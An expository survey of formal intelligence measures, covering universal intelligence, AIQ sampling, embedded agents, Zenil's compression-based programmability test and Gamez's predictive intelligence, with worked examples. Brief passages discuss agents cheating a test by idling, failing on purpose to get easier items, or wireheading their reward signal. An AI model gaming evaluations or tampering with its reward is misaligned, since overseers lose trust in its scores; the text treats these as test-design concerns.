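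Universal intelligence measures only an agent's behaviour, so a gigantic look-up table that gave the same responses as a clever algorithm would get the same score, as would a program that took a century to choose each action. Legg and Hutter accept this deliberately. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

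### A test that can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, argue against the obvious way to turn the formula into a test, which is to draw a random sample of environments, stop each one after a fixed number of rounds, and replace K with something computable. They estimate that environments with a complexity of 4 or less would carry about 95% of the weight, so the sample would consist almost entirely of tiny environments. Many of these give the same reward whatever the agent does.

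Complex environments have a different drawback, which is that an agent may never encounter their complexity. For example, an environment with two possible actions might be simple unless the agent performs one particular sequence of n actions, which leads to a very complicated region. The environment's description is long, but an agent that acts at random has only one chance in 2ⁿ of seeing the complicated region.

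Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore restrict the environments in two ways. An environment must be reward-sensitive, so that at every point the agent has at least two possible courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of rounds. The agent may make a mistake it can't undo, but its later actions must still affect its reward. The environment must also be balanced, which means that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and an agent that acts at random has an expected total reward of zero.

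In their example, a robot faces three cells, each with its own button. One cell contains a white ball, another contains a black ball, and the third is empty. The robot earns 1 for pressing the white ball's button, −1 for the black ball's and 0 for the empty cell's. Four arrangements of the balls are equally likely, and in two of them the white ball is in the first cell. Always pressing the first button earns an average of 0.5, always pressing the second or always pressing the third earns −0.25, and pressing at random earns 0.

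In place of K they use a complexity that includes running time, adapted from an idea of Leonid Levin's:

Kt_max(μ, n) = min { |p| + log₂ t(p, n) }

Here p ranges over the programs that simulate μ, and t(p, n) is the most computing steps p takes for any response in the first n rounds. A 40-bit program that needs up to 1,024 steps per response gives 40 + 10 = 50. A 35-bit program for the same environment that sometimes needs a million steps gives about 55, so the longer program determines the complexity because its total is lower. Limiting the rounds to n makes this complexity computable, and counting time excludes environments that would leave the agent waiting for hours.

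The test begins with a complexity level of 1 and a time slot of one microsecond, because the tester may know nothing about the agent's ability or speed. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a balanced, reward-sensitive environment at about the current level that the agent has not met before.
2. Let the agent interact with it until the time slot ends, and record its average reward r.
3. Multiply the level by 1 + r/2, so that success leads to harder environments and failure to easier ones.
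4. Make the time slot half as long again.

Whenever the tester stops, the score is the average of all the recorded rewards. A slow agent loses little from the very short first time slots, because the slots grow to more than a second after 35 environments, which take about three seconds in total.

Some rules prevent cheating. A fast agent could act at random until it happened to be ahead and then do nothing for the rest of the slot. The test therefore counts only a fraction of the agent's actions, equal to the fraction of the slot that had passed when it last acted. If the agent takes ten actions in the first ten seconds of a 100-second slot and then stops, only the first action counts. An agent could also fail on purpose to return to easy environments, but the level falls in proportion to the negative rewards, which count toward the final average.

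The adaptation creates another problem. The level rises as long as rewards are positive, so it might rise until every agent, strong or weak, only breaks even and all the averages drift towards zero. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect able agents to keep earning rewards because large environments contain many simple patterns, but they do not confirm that this holds for their version of complexity.

### Sampling short programs

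Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoid calculating complexity at all. They use programs written by random coin tosses, as in Levin's coding theorem, so short programs turn up more often and a plain average over the sample already contains the weights:

AIQ(π) = (1/N) Σ V(π, pᵢ)

N is the number of programs, and V(π, pᵢ) is now the reward the agent earned in one run with program pᵢ. AIQ stands for Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient.

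Legg and Veness chose BF as the reference machine. BF is a programming language with only eight symbols, for operations such as moving along a tape, adding 1, reading, writing and looping. They added a ninth symbol that writes a random value. In each round, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward, scaled to between −100 and 100, and an observation. The program has 1,000 steps per round, and about 90% of programs finish in time. Legg and Veness discard the rest, along with programs that never read or never write. They run each remaining program twice, once with the sign of every reward reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

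They tested a random agent and five learners. Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. MC-AIXI, a runnable approximation to AIXI, builds a model of its environment and simulates possible futures. They ran every agent except MC-AIXI, which was too slow, on 10,000 sampled programs.

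In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked, from lowest score to highest, Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ), MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness expected. All the learners scored lower in shorter runs, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per move consistently raised its score, but lengthening the history its model could use seemed to stop helping at a depth of about 8.

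These were small learning programs of their time, and one cannot draw conclusions about present systems from the experiment. It does show that one can estimate something close to Υ on ordinary computers and get a ranking that agrees with what the researchers already believed about the agents, though Legg and Veness acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. The ranking also held under small changes to BF, such as a different number of tape symbols, but this does not show that it would hold under larger changes to the reference machine.

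Nearly 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness used a sampling method that cut this share to about 20%, and adjusted the average to compensate. Programs of fewer than five symbols made dull environments, while many with around 30 looked incomprehensible to them. They know only the length of one program that produces each environment, not the environment's complexity. This takes much less computation, since the C-test's designers had to run more than two trillion programs to establish the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

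Legg and Veness contrast their method with a test by Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues that does use a compressor, but on environments rather than behaviour. Each environment had three, six or nine randomly connected states, and the test measured its complexity by the size of its gzipped description. People did no better in these environments than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that the random structure suited algorithms better than it suited people.

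### When the environment computes the agent

In both of these tests, the agent stays outside the environment. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove that separation in stages.

They begin with limits on computation, following Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality, where the goal is to find the best program that a given computer can run. The agent gets a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of computing steps per round, and if it hasn't chosen an action by the end of those steps, a default action is used instead. AIXI would never choose an action within these limits. The program may also rewrite itself, so in each round it produces both an action and the program for the next round. A computer outside the environment still runs the program.

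Next, they move the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent now proposes the next version of itself, and the environment returns the version that will run, which may be altered. Separate actions and observations become unnecessary, because the environment can read and write them directly in the agent's memory. As a result, no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its code, always gives it zero reward, and always gives every other agent the maximum reward.

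At this stage, an outside machine with unlimited power still works out what the agent does. In the last step the environment does this too. The agent's proposal and the environment's response merge into one event, the change from one state of the agent to the next, and a single rule ρ governs it. The value of a history h, the sequence of states so far, is

V(h) = Σ ρ(π | h) · [γₜ · u(hπ) + V(hπ)]

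The sum runs over every possible next state π. ρ(π | h) is the probability of that state given the history, and hπ is the history with that state added. The utility u is a number between 0 and 1 that states how good the history is, and γₜ is the weight of step t, with all the weights adding up to 1. Since V appears on both sides, one can unfold the formula step by step, and V turns out to be the expected weighted sum of all future utilities. The optimal agent is the initial program with the highest value:

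π* = argmax V(π₁), over all programs π₁ of at most l bits

Without the limit l, the best initial program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring describe l as the number of bits that the programmers are ready to use. The limit applies only at the start, after which the agent can grow or shrink as the environment permits. The formula has no time limit because the environment's dynamics determine how much the agent computes.

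Orseau and Ring's example is a square of 100 by 100 cells in the Game of Life, so l is 10,000 bits, and u is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside the square, the agent's "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. If the first 1,000 steps have equal weight and later ones have none, a square whose heart survives for 400 steps on average has a value of about 0.4. They suggest that the best square may have to learn about its surroundings and respond to them intelligently. But if an inert barrier could stop every glider, a square with a barrier and no capacity to learn would score just as well.

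Υ depends only on an agent's responses, so a fast program and a slow one that give the same responses get the same score. The embedded measure can distinguish them, because the slow program may still be calculating when the glider hits. It can also distinguish a robust program from a fragile one. AIXI cannot represent the possibility of damage or upgrades to its own code, whereas an embedded agent can in principle predict them.

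Algorithmic complexity is almost absent from the formula, but it enters through ρ if ρ is a mixture of all computable environments that gives simpler ones more weight. Orseau and Ring prefer such a mixture for expressing ignorance of the true environment. They also allow ρ to be an accurate model of a single world, in which case the value applies only to that world.

With the universal mixture, V is as uncomputable as Υ. If the world is computable and fully specified and the number of steps is finite, one could in principle simulate every initial program, but a square of 10,000 cells has 2^10,000 starting patterns. A computer could store the optimal program, which is a string of at most l bits, but we lack a way to find it. The paper doesn't calculate a value for any actual agent, and Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we know little about the right ρ for our universe. They also leave open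 where the agent ends and the environment begins, since the boundary may blur as soon as the two interact.

### Environments that contain similar agents

An agent can also run into trouble when its environment contains other agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why the standard theory does not cover this case.

AIXI's class of environments is slightly wider than the class of computable environments. It contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approach from below, with estimates that never decrease. If the true environment belongs to this class, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth, AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

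A program can approach AIXI's predictions from below, but not its choices. A choice depends on which of two expected rewards is larger, and a later revision to either estimate may reverse the answer. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore outside the class that the first one considers, so the guarantee no longer applies and the first AIXI may never learn to predict the second.

Weaker agents can face the same difficulty. Suppose two players repeatedly choose heads or tails, with one trying to match the other and the other trying to differ. Each assumes the opponent chooses heads with some fixed probability, so each counts the opponent's past choices and responds to the more frequent one. Both are wrong, because each player's choices depend on what the other has done. If we add counting players to the list of possible opponents, the best response becomes a strategy that outguesses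 a counting player, and that strategy isn't on the list either. Meulemans and colleagues describe the solution as a fixed point, a class of hypotheses rich enough to contain the best responses to itself.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs such a class with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can themselves consult it. A program can query the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to print 1, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, so that the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half. Bayesian agents that use this class can assign a positive probability to environments containing equally powerful agents. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*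 (2025) shows that suitable strategies exist for every computable game and are limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but nothing indicates when they have settled.

Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with "universes", which generate the agent's actions as well as its observations, so the agent has to predict both. A universe that runs one program twice has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs of the same size, so an agent that favours simple universes will treat its own behaviour as evidence about how other agents will behave.

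The practical effect on universal intelligence is smaller than it may seem. Any agent that someone could build is computable, so a computable environment with a copy of the agent in it is still computable and belongs to E. But if the shortest description of the agent takes a million bits, an environment with a copy written into it will usually need about as many, and its weight will be around 2^−1,000,000. Such environments therefore have almost no influence on the agent's score in Legg and Hutter's formula.

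### Objections to scoring by reward

Gamez (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, rejects reward as a basis for measuring intelligence. He points out that drinking beer and watching Netflix are highly rewarding but have very little to do with IQ. Highly intelligent people may even get less reward than others because they set harder goals. Artificial agents could choose goals that need no intelligence. For example, in an environment that switches randomly between 0 and 1, an agent could adopt every possible pattern for the next 1,000 steps as a goal and be certain to achieve one of them.

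Legg and Hutter's framework addresses this because the environment determines the rewards and the agent can't substitute its own goals. An environment that gives every agent the same reward whatever it does adds the same amount to every agent's score, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe exclude such environments by requiring them to be reward-sensitive. The beer example shows that reward in one everyday environment is a poor guide to intelligence. Legg and Hutter would accept this, since it is why they sum over all computable environments.

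Gamez observes that "reward" and "punishment" are human labels, and that to a computer one variable is like another. Reward-based tests assume that the agent tries to increase one particular signal. In Legg and Veness's test, an agent that skilfully minimised the signal would get a very negative score, although it would need much the same understanding of its environment as one that maximised it. Legg and Hutter reply that without a goal an agent's intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That is a reason to give the agent a goal, but a low score could still mean either that the agent is unable to earn reward or that it isn't trying to.

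Gamez also argues that reward-based measures confuse intelligence with strength. Two agents want to move a heavy rock 50 metres and work out equally good plans, but only one is strong enough to carry out its plan, so it gets the reward and the higher score. In Legg and Hutter's framework, however, an agent only sends symbols, and whatever turns a symbol into a push belongs to the environment. The strong body and the weak body are therefore two environments, and a fair comparison tests both agents in each. This reply is convincing for a program that a tester can connect to different bodies. It doesn't help with Orseau and Ring's measure, where the initial program includes everything inside the boundary, so a protective barrier counts towards the value just as much as a good plan.

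His last objection concerns agents that reward themselves. If the reward is a variable in the agent's memory, the agent can increase it directly, which is called wireheading. Legg and Hutter agree that their framework would become meaningless if agents controlled their own rewards, and compare the human case to taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the state of the environment and issues the reward, but for simplicity they treat this system as part of the environment. Orseau and Ring's utility function is also outside the agent's control, because it belongs to the definition of V and need not appear in the agent's program. Changing a variable called "reward" would not affect the value unless u depended on that variable. Wireheading therefore doesn't undermine either definition, but anyone testing a real machine still has to keep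 the agent from tampering with the channel that delivers the reward.

Gamez's own measure leaves out reward and scores the accuracy of an agent's predictions. *On the universal definition of intelligence* sees many merits in such definitions but objects that they don't explain how an agent benefits from a correct prediction. It proposes counting the ability to benefit as a second component of intelligence.

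## Zenil's test: how a system's compressed output responds to its input

Hector Zenil meant his 2014 test for robots, molecules and living things as well as computers. The tester changes the input to a system, records what the system does each time, and compresses the records. If the compressed lengths vary a lot from one input to the next, Zenil concludes that the system responds to its surroundings, which he treats as a mark of intelligence. The test needs no reward, whereas a tester measuring universal intelligence has to supply one and assume that the agent is trying to earn it.

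### The compressor as judge

In Alan Turing's test, an interrogator asks a hidden respondent written questions, and a computer passes if it often persuades the interrogator that it is human. Zenil replaces the interrogator with a lossless compressor. The questions become inputs, such as stimuli or starting positions, and the answers become records of behaviour. The compressor gives one number for each record, its compressed length. Zenil thinks a compressor resembles a human judge because both detect some patterns and miss others.

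The analogy with Turing's test is loose, since the compressor only measures the system's outputs and somebody else has to choose the inputs. Zenil (2013), in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test*, replies that the system under test can include a program that generates its inputs. That makes the test self-contained, but somebody still has to write the program. Unlike Turing's test, this one has no human respondent for comparison, and its result is a matter of degree.

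Zenil looks at how the compressed length of a system's output changes when its input changes. He holds that neither a machine that does nothing nor one that behaves at random should count as intelligent, whoever the observer is. A single compressed length would be a poor score because noise would get the highest score.

### The formula

Zenil calls his measure programmability and defines it as

ℂₜⁿ(M) = ∂f(M, t, n) / ∂t

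M is the system, t is the time it runs for, n is the number of inputs, and f is the system's variability. The 2014 paper describes f in words, while Zenil (2012), in *What is Nature-like Computation?*, writes it out:

f(M, t, n) = φ( Σ |C(Mₜ(iⱼ)) − C(Mₜ(iⱼ₊₁))| / (t(n − 1)) )

The inputs i₁, i₂ and so on come in order from a list, E. Mₜ(iⱼ) is the record of what M does in t steps when its input is iⱼ. C is the compressed length, as before, while the double-struck ℂ is the score. The sum adds the absolute differences in compressed length between the records for neighbouring inputs. Dividing by n − 1, the number of neighbouring pairs, gives the average difference, and dividing that by t gives the average per step. φ stands for fitting a curve, in practice a straight line, to these averages for longer and longer runs.

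The procedure is then:

1. List the inputs in an order in which neighbours differ as little as possible.
2. Run the system on each input for t steps and record its behaviour.
3. Compress each record and work out the average difference per step.
4. Repeat with larger values of t and fit a line to the results. The slope of the line is the score.

### Three invented machines

Suppose three drawing machines each have a dial with settings from 0 to 3. At each step, each machine adds a row to its picture, first one cell, then three, then five, so a picture has t² cells after t steps. Suppose also that the compressor needs 100 bits for a blank picture of any size, plus about one bit for each cell in an irregular texture.

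The first machine leaves every cell blank at every dial setting. The second sets each cell by a coin toss, whatever the dial setting. The third fills none, a quarter, half or three quarters of the picture with irregular texture, depending on the dial.

| Machine | Steps | Compressed bits at settings 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Average difference per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 100 | 100; 100; 100; 100 | 0 |
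| Blank | 200 | 100; 100; 100; 100 | 0 |
| Noise | 100 | 10,112; 10,109; 10,115; 10,110 | 0.047 |
| Noise | 200 | 40,111; 40,116; 40,113; 40,109 | 0.020 |
| Dial-controlled | 100 | 100; 2,600; 5,100; 7,600 | 25 |
| Dial-controlled | 200 | 100; 10,100; 20,100; 30,100 | 50 |

For the dial-controlled machine at 100 steps, the three differences add up to 7,500, and dividing by 100 × 3 gives 25. At 200 steps the result is 50, so the slope is 25/100 = 0.25. The blank machine scores 0 and the noise machine about −0.0003. The noise machine draws the most complex pictures of the three, but its score is almost the same as the blank machine's.

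The formula also works poorly for a machine whose dial selects horizontal stripes, vertical stripes, a checkerboard or solid black. The user has complete control over the picture, but all four pictures compress to about the same length, so the score is close to zero. Zenil considers this objection and replies that as compressors get closer to the true algorithmic complexity, they will eventually separate processes that differ in complexity. That is true, but it doesn't help here, because different pictures can have the same complexity. Comparing the pictures directly, by the information they share, would work better.

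The other machine ignores its dial and tosses a single coin at the start of each run to choose between a blank picture and a noisy one. About half of all neighbouring pairs will then differ by t² bits, so the expected slope is 0.5, twice that of the machine that does respond to its dial. This problem doesn't arise for cellular automata, on which Zenil developed the measure, because they always produce the same output from the same starting state. With an animal or a robot, a tester would have to repeat each input several times and allow for the variation between repeats.

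### Scores for cellular automata

The numerical results come from Zenil (2009), *Compression-Based Investigation of the Dynamical Properties of Cellular Automata and Other Systems*. Elementary cellular automata are simpler relatives of the Game of Life. Each consists of a single row of black or white cells, and a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next colour for each of the eight possible colour combinations of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, each identified by a number. The input is the starting row, and the record is the picture formed by stacking the successive rows.

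Zenil ordered the starting rows by a Gray code, which lists binary numbers so that each differs from the one before it by a single bit. He found that 40 starting rows and 200 steps were enough to tell the rules apart. He compressed the outputs with Deflate, the method gzip uses.

Rule 22 had the highest score, 2.5. Its average difference per step rose from 3.0 to 24 over the first ten run lengths. Rule 30, which looks random from almost any start, scored −0.0030, and its average difference stayed between 0.24 and 0.61. Rule 1, a very simple rule, scored nearly the same as Rule 30, at −0.0028. The noisy and monotonous invented machines also had similar scores.

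Rule 110 scored 0.27. It produces small structures that travel and collide, and with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation. Rule 22 scored about nine times as high, although Zenil (2012) remarks in *On the Dynamic Qualitative Behaviour of Universal Computation* that it seems restricted to a few possible evolutions. Rule 22 produces a regular nested pattern from some starting rows and a disordered one from others, and changing one cell can be enough to switch between them. A high score can therefore mean that a system switches between two kinds of behaviour. Zenil conjectures only that any system capable of efficient universal computation has a score above zero, and he says that a system with a score above zero need not be capable of it.

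The top of the scale is also unclear. *A Behavioural Foundation* states in one place that the score of a universal computer tends to 1 and in another that it tends to infinity. Rule 22 scores 2.5, which is above the first of these limits, though it may not be universal.

The formula is harder to apply to an agent that makes one move per round. The picture drawn by a cellular automaton can widen at every step, so the differences in compressed length can grow faster than t. An agent that chooses between left and right produces only one bit per round, so after t rounds the compressed lengths of two of its records can differ by at most about t bits, and the average difference per step cannot rise much above 1. Over a long test the slope must therefore approach zero, however well the agent responds. For such agents, comparing the averages themselves would make more sense than comparing their slope.

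### Molecules, lamps and robot arms

The 2014 paper discusses an application to porphyrins but gives no scores of its own. Porphyrins are flat molecules that can assemble themselves into larger shapes on a surface. Terrazas, Zenil and Krasnogor (2013), in *Exploring Programmable Self-Assembly in Non-DNA based Molecular Computing*, simulated two species of porphyrin as square tiles on a 256 by 256 grid. The inputs were four binding energies, which set how strongly the molecules stick to their own kind, to the other kind and to the surface. The researchers ran every combination of ten values for three of these energies and six values for the fourth, then compressed an image of each result.

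Images with similar compression ratios showed similar shapes. In one series, only the energy between the two species changed. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 electronvolts increased the compressed length from 535 to 2,817, and at 1.0 electronvolts the length was 6,519. Terrazas and colleagues also compared pairs of images by the information they share, which is the kind of comparison needed for the machine with four regular patterns. The results can help a chemist find the settings that produce a certain shape. They also show that a system nobody would call intelligent can respond strongly to its inputs.

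*A Behavioural Foundation* places everyday objects on the scale without measuring them. A rock looks the same whatever one does to it, within reason, so it gets 0. A lamp has two inputs and two behaviours, on and off, so it gets a value very close to 0. The paper places human brains and general-purpose computers far above any threshold one might set for calling something a computer.

Zenil suggests projecting a robot arm's movements onto three perpendicular planes and recording two coordinates in each, so that every position becomes a point with six coordinates. An arm that repeats one task on an assembly line traces a periodic pattern, which compresses well. If it also doesn't react to its surroundings, Zenil assigns it very low intelligence, because the only way to change its behaviour is to open it up or rewrite its program. When an arm does react, the record of stimuli paired with movements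 becomes less compressible, and he assigns it a higher complexity. But an arm that moved at random would produce an even less compressible record. To rule out random movement, one must again compare the compressed lengths for different inputs.

### Why the result depends on the observer and the context

Zenil regards intelligence as something observers attribute to a system, and observers with different expectations may disagree. He therefore presents ℂ as a family of measures, with one member for each lossless compressor. He counts this as an advantage, but only part of the variation between compressors reflects the system itself. If gzip and a better compressor give the same robot different scores, the difference shows only which patterns each program can find.

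The dependence on context is easier to defend. Zenil borrows an example from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who points out that a dishwasher succeeds because people have built a small environment suited to a very simple machine. It can do nothing outside that box. Zenil writes C(α, E) for the intelligence of an agent α in an environment E, and states that there is always another environment in which the value is different.

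The tester's choice of inputs matters just as much. Zenil admits that a tester could pick inputs that make a system look better or worse, but argues that this can work for only a finite number of inputs, because a complete list must eventually include every possible one. Any real test also stops after a finite number of inputs, so a tester could still bias its result.

Later work shows that a short list of inputs can miss a lot of what a rule can do. In the 2009 results, the random-looking rule 45 scored only 0.026. *Cross-boundary Behavioural Reprogrammability Reveals Evidence of Pervasive Universality* (Riedel and Zenil, 2015) describes a search for starting rows that would make one rule imitate another. Riedel and Zenil replaced every white cell with one fixed block of cells and every black cell with another, ran the rule, and translated the blocks back into single cells. With blocks of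 ten cells, rule 45 exactly reproduces the simple rule 15, taking ten steps for each step of rule 15. They conclude that the uncontrollability of such rules is "only apparent".

These special starting rows are an extremely small share of all starting rows, so a test with 40 ordinary ones is unlikely to include any. A low score is therefore weak evidence that nobody can program a system. It may still show that programming the system is difficult, which is closer to what Zenil wanted to measure. The 2015 search found no better way to discover the right blocks than trying them all.

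### From responsiveness to intelligence

Zenil writes that, for a general-purpose machine, reacting to the environment is "a sound requirement for intelligent behaviour". *Testing biological models for non-linear sensitivity with a programmability test* (Zenil, Ball and Tegnér, 2013) makes a similar claim about life, that it requires varied behaviour and sensitivity to stimuli. A necessary condition can exclude a rock, but it can't rank the systems that satisfy it. Zenil nevertheless uses C(α, E) as the intelligence of an agent, and the 2014 paper gives no real argument for moving from a requirement to a quantity.

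A thermostat responds reliably to temperature but is not intelligent, and Zenil's measure should rightly give it a score about as low as the lamp's. A thermostat can only switch the heating on or off, and its record will usually be a simple pattern that compresses to a short file whether the room is warm or cold.

The measure cannot, however, exclude systems whose responses are varied but purposeless. The dial-controlled drawing machine scores well for varying the amount of clutter in a picture. The formula does not account for the purpose of a response, so a brilliant reaction and a pointless one count equally if they change the compressed length by the same amount. Legg and Hutter's reward has its own problems, but it does distinguish between the two.

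A useful response can lower the score. Suppose a robot carries a full cup across different floors without spilling. If the tester records the cup's movement, the record is smooth on every floor, and the robot scores as low as a rock would. If the tester records the robot's joints instead, the records will probably vary with the floor, and the score may be high.

Zenil suggests accounting for usefulness by comparing the system with a target. His example is a robotic hand that has to pick up fragile objects. The tester records which combinations of weight and pressure lead to a successful hold, does the same for a human hand, and counts the robot as successful if the two results are similar. This answers the objection for tasks that some known system already does well. But it measures resemblance to that system, so a robot that discovered a better grip than ours might score lower.

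Requiring responsiveness also raises doubts, because a program can work on a mathematical problem for a week without reacting to anything. Zenil replies that somebody had to give it the problem, so a long enough record will include an interaction. This reply works if the tester can restart the program with other problems and wait for the answers, but it doesn't cover structured behaviour that no input explains. When Zenil and colleagues applied complexity estimates to the flight of fruit flies, they found signs of non-random behaviour even without external stimuli. Programmability can't be used to measure this, because there is no input to vary.

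## Predictive intelligence: accuracy adjusted for complexity

Gamez scores an agent by how accurately it predicts what it will sense. His measure needs no reward, and unlike Zenil's test it doesn't depend on how much the agent's behaviour varies, so an agent that sits still and predicts everything correctly can get a high score. The measure uses complexity to lower the score for predictions that are too easy and to keep an agent from earning the same score again in environments that are nearly alike.

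### The case for prediction

Gamez proposes that prediction is the most important part of intelligence in both living things and machines. If so, we can measure a system's intelligence by measuring how well it predicts. His main argument is that a perfect predictor would know what follows from every possible action, so it could plan by choosing the actions most likely to achieve any goal. A tester can therefore measure an agent's understanding of its environment separately from its goals and physical strength.

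Gamez also draws on theories that each layer of the brain predicts the activity of the layer below, compares the prediction with the actual activity, and passes the error back up. That would explain why the brain has more connections running down through its layers than up. He acknowledges that there is little evidence for these theories, but argues that if they are even partly right, brains that predict better should be more intelligent.

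Intelligence tests provide some more direct support. *On the universal definition of intelligence* quotes an argument from Gamez (2025), in *P*, a revised version of the measure. Many tests ask people to continue a series of numbers or shapes, and scores on one such test, Raven's matrices, correlate strongly with general intelligence, so predicting the next item probably draws on intelligence. This doesn't show that prediction is the most important component, because vocabulary scores also correlate with general intelligence, and explaining what a word means is not a prediction in any ordinary sense.

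Some behaviour involves no prediction. In a commentary on sheep, Gamez contrasts their predictive intelligence with automatic behaviours that need no intelligence. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence cannot make this distinction because it measures only what an agent does. Gamez has to look inside the agent, and a system that behaved well without making predictions would score zero.

### A robot, a dog and a person in one room

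To check a prediction, we have to compare it with something. If I predict rain, I can look out of the window later, and another person can do the same because we sense much the same world. Gamez asks what happens when the agents are less alike, such as a Khepera (a small wheeled robot), a dog and a person in the same room. The basic Khepera has only ultrasonic distance sensors, so it detects only the distances to objects at its own height, which it might convert into a flat map. The dog perceives a three-dimensional room with few colours and a detailed distribution of smells. The person sees many more colours, smells less, and recognises that a pattern on the wall is a map.

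None of these descriptions of the room would work as a standard for testing all three agents. A physical description, giving the state of every elementary particle, would be neutral, but nobody can measure that fully. Testing the person on smells or the dog on colours would be unfair, since neither can sense them properly. Gamez therefore compares each agent's predictions with that agent's own later internal states. The robot has to predict its distance readings, and the dog has to predict what it will see and smell. Biologists use the term "umwelt" for the environment as an animal's senses and memory present it. Jakob von Uexküll introduced the term in the early twentieth century.

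This is fair to each agent, but it doesn't make their tasks equally hard. When a ball bounces around the room, the person and the dog can follow it and predict its path. The robot detects the ball only when the ball crosses the plane of its sensors, so the sensor readings change without warning. Gamez therefore expects agents with more sensors and richer representations to score higher.

That expectation is hard to reconcile with his objection that reward scores a physically strong agent above a weak one with an equally good plan. His own measure scores an agent with a camera above one with the same program and no camera. A camera is a piece of equipment, like an arm. I would accept that a rich representation of the world is part of intelligence in a way that muscles are not, but only for what the agent makes of its sensor readings.

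### From one prediction to a score

The agent has internal states, such as sensor readings, and at any moment it predicts their later values. Each prediction is a probability distribution. In Gamez's example, an agent gives the value 35 a probability of 0.7 and the value 37 a probability of 0.3. The timing can be uncertain too. If the agent expects the change in two, three or four seconds with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, it gives a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to a reading of 35 in exactly three seconds. People also make predictions about the past or distant places, such as about the Big Bang or what their children are eating at school, but a tester can check these only if some evidence later reaches the person.

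The tester exposes the agent to every distinct state of the environment. Two states are distinct if they lead to different internal states in the agent, so the list of distinct states depends on the agent as well as the environment. For an agent that can't detect colour, a light that flashes red and then green is the same as one that flashes green and then red. For an agent that can store only one digit, the sequences 1010 and 010 are the same.

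To compare a prediction P with the distribution Q that actually occurs, Gamez uses the Hellinger distance:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The sum runs over the possible values, with pᵢ and qᵢ as their probabilities under P and Q. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no possible value in common. The match is 1 − H, so a higher match means the distributions are more alike. In the example above, if the reading really is 35 in 70% of cases and 37 in the rest, the match is 1. If it is always 35, the match is 0.596, and if it is always 37, the match is 0.327.

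Gamez adds up the matches over all distinct states s, all internal states i and all prediction times t. He then multiplies the total by a measure of how complex the predictions are:

PI = (K/L) · Σₛ Σᵢ Σₜ [1 − H(Pᵢₜ, Iᵢₜ)]

Pᵢₜ is the prediction for internal state i at time t, and Iᵢₜ is the distribution that occurs. L is the length of all the recorded predictions, and K is their length after lossless compression, used in place of their algorithmic complexity. PI is the agent's predictive intelligence in one environment.

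Suppose an agent has four sensors, predicts each one at three future times, and encounters 50 distinct states. It makes 4 × 3 × 50 = 600 predictions. If their average match is 0.8, the matches total 480, and if the prediction record compresses to half its length, PI is 240.

The factor K/L adjusts for some environments being much easier to predict than others. An agent in a room where nothing changes can predict every reading correctly, but its predictions are all the same, so the record compresses to almost nothing and the score stays low.

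We can rearrange the formula to see what it measures. If each of the N predictions takes b bits to write down, then L = N × b, and the score becomes

PI = K × (average match) / b

With 600 predictions of 8 bits each, L is 4,800 bits, K is 2,400, and 2,400 × 0.8 / 8 is again 240. The score is thus the compressed size of the predictions multiplied by their average accuracy and divided by the size of one uncompressed prediction. Storing the same predictions in 16 bits instead of 8 would roughly halve the score, because the extra bits lengthen the record but barely increase its compressed size. Comparing agents therefore requires a common file format. The record also has to be long enough for the compressor to work properly.

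### What a guess earns

Gamez points out that random guesses usually match the true distribution to some degree, much as they earn some marks in a multiple-choice test. For example, suppose a light is certain to be on, and an agent that knows nothing gives "on" and "off" a probability of 0.5 each. Then H is √(1 − √0.5) = 0.541, so the match is about 0.459, nearly half of the maximum.

The complexity factor can make this worse. An invented example has 1,000 states and two kinds of light, one that is always on and one that a fair coin controls. An agent can predict "on" every time, give both outcomes an even chance every time, or pick an outcome at random and predict it with complete confidence. Confident random guesses form an incompressible record, so K/L is close to 1. The example also assumes that repeated identical predictions compress to 16% of their length. That figure is also invented,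 but the matches follow from Gamez's formula.

| Environment | Predictions | Summed match | K/L | Score | Score after subtracting an even-chance guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | "On" every time | 1,000 | 0.16 | 160 | 87 |
| Always on | Even chances every time | 459 | 0.16 | 73 | 0 |
| Fair coin | Even chances every time | 1,000 | 0.16 | 160 | 0 |
| Fair coin | Confident random guesses | 459 | 1 | 459 | −541 |

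The agent that guesses at random scores 459, nearly three times as much as the agent that predicts the constant light perfectly. The guesser also outscores an agent in its own environment that has worked out that the coin is fair, so the difference between the environments cannot fully explain its high score. This second comparison is the kind Gamez intends PI for, because both agents are in the same environment.

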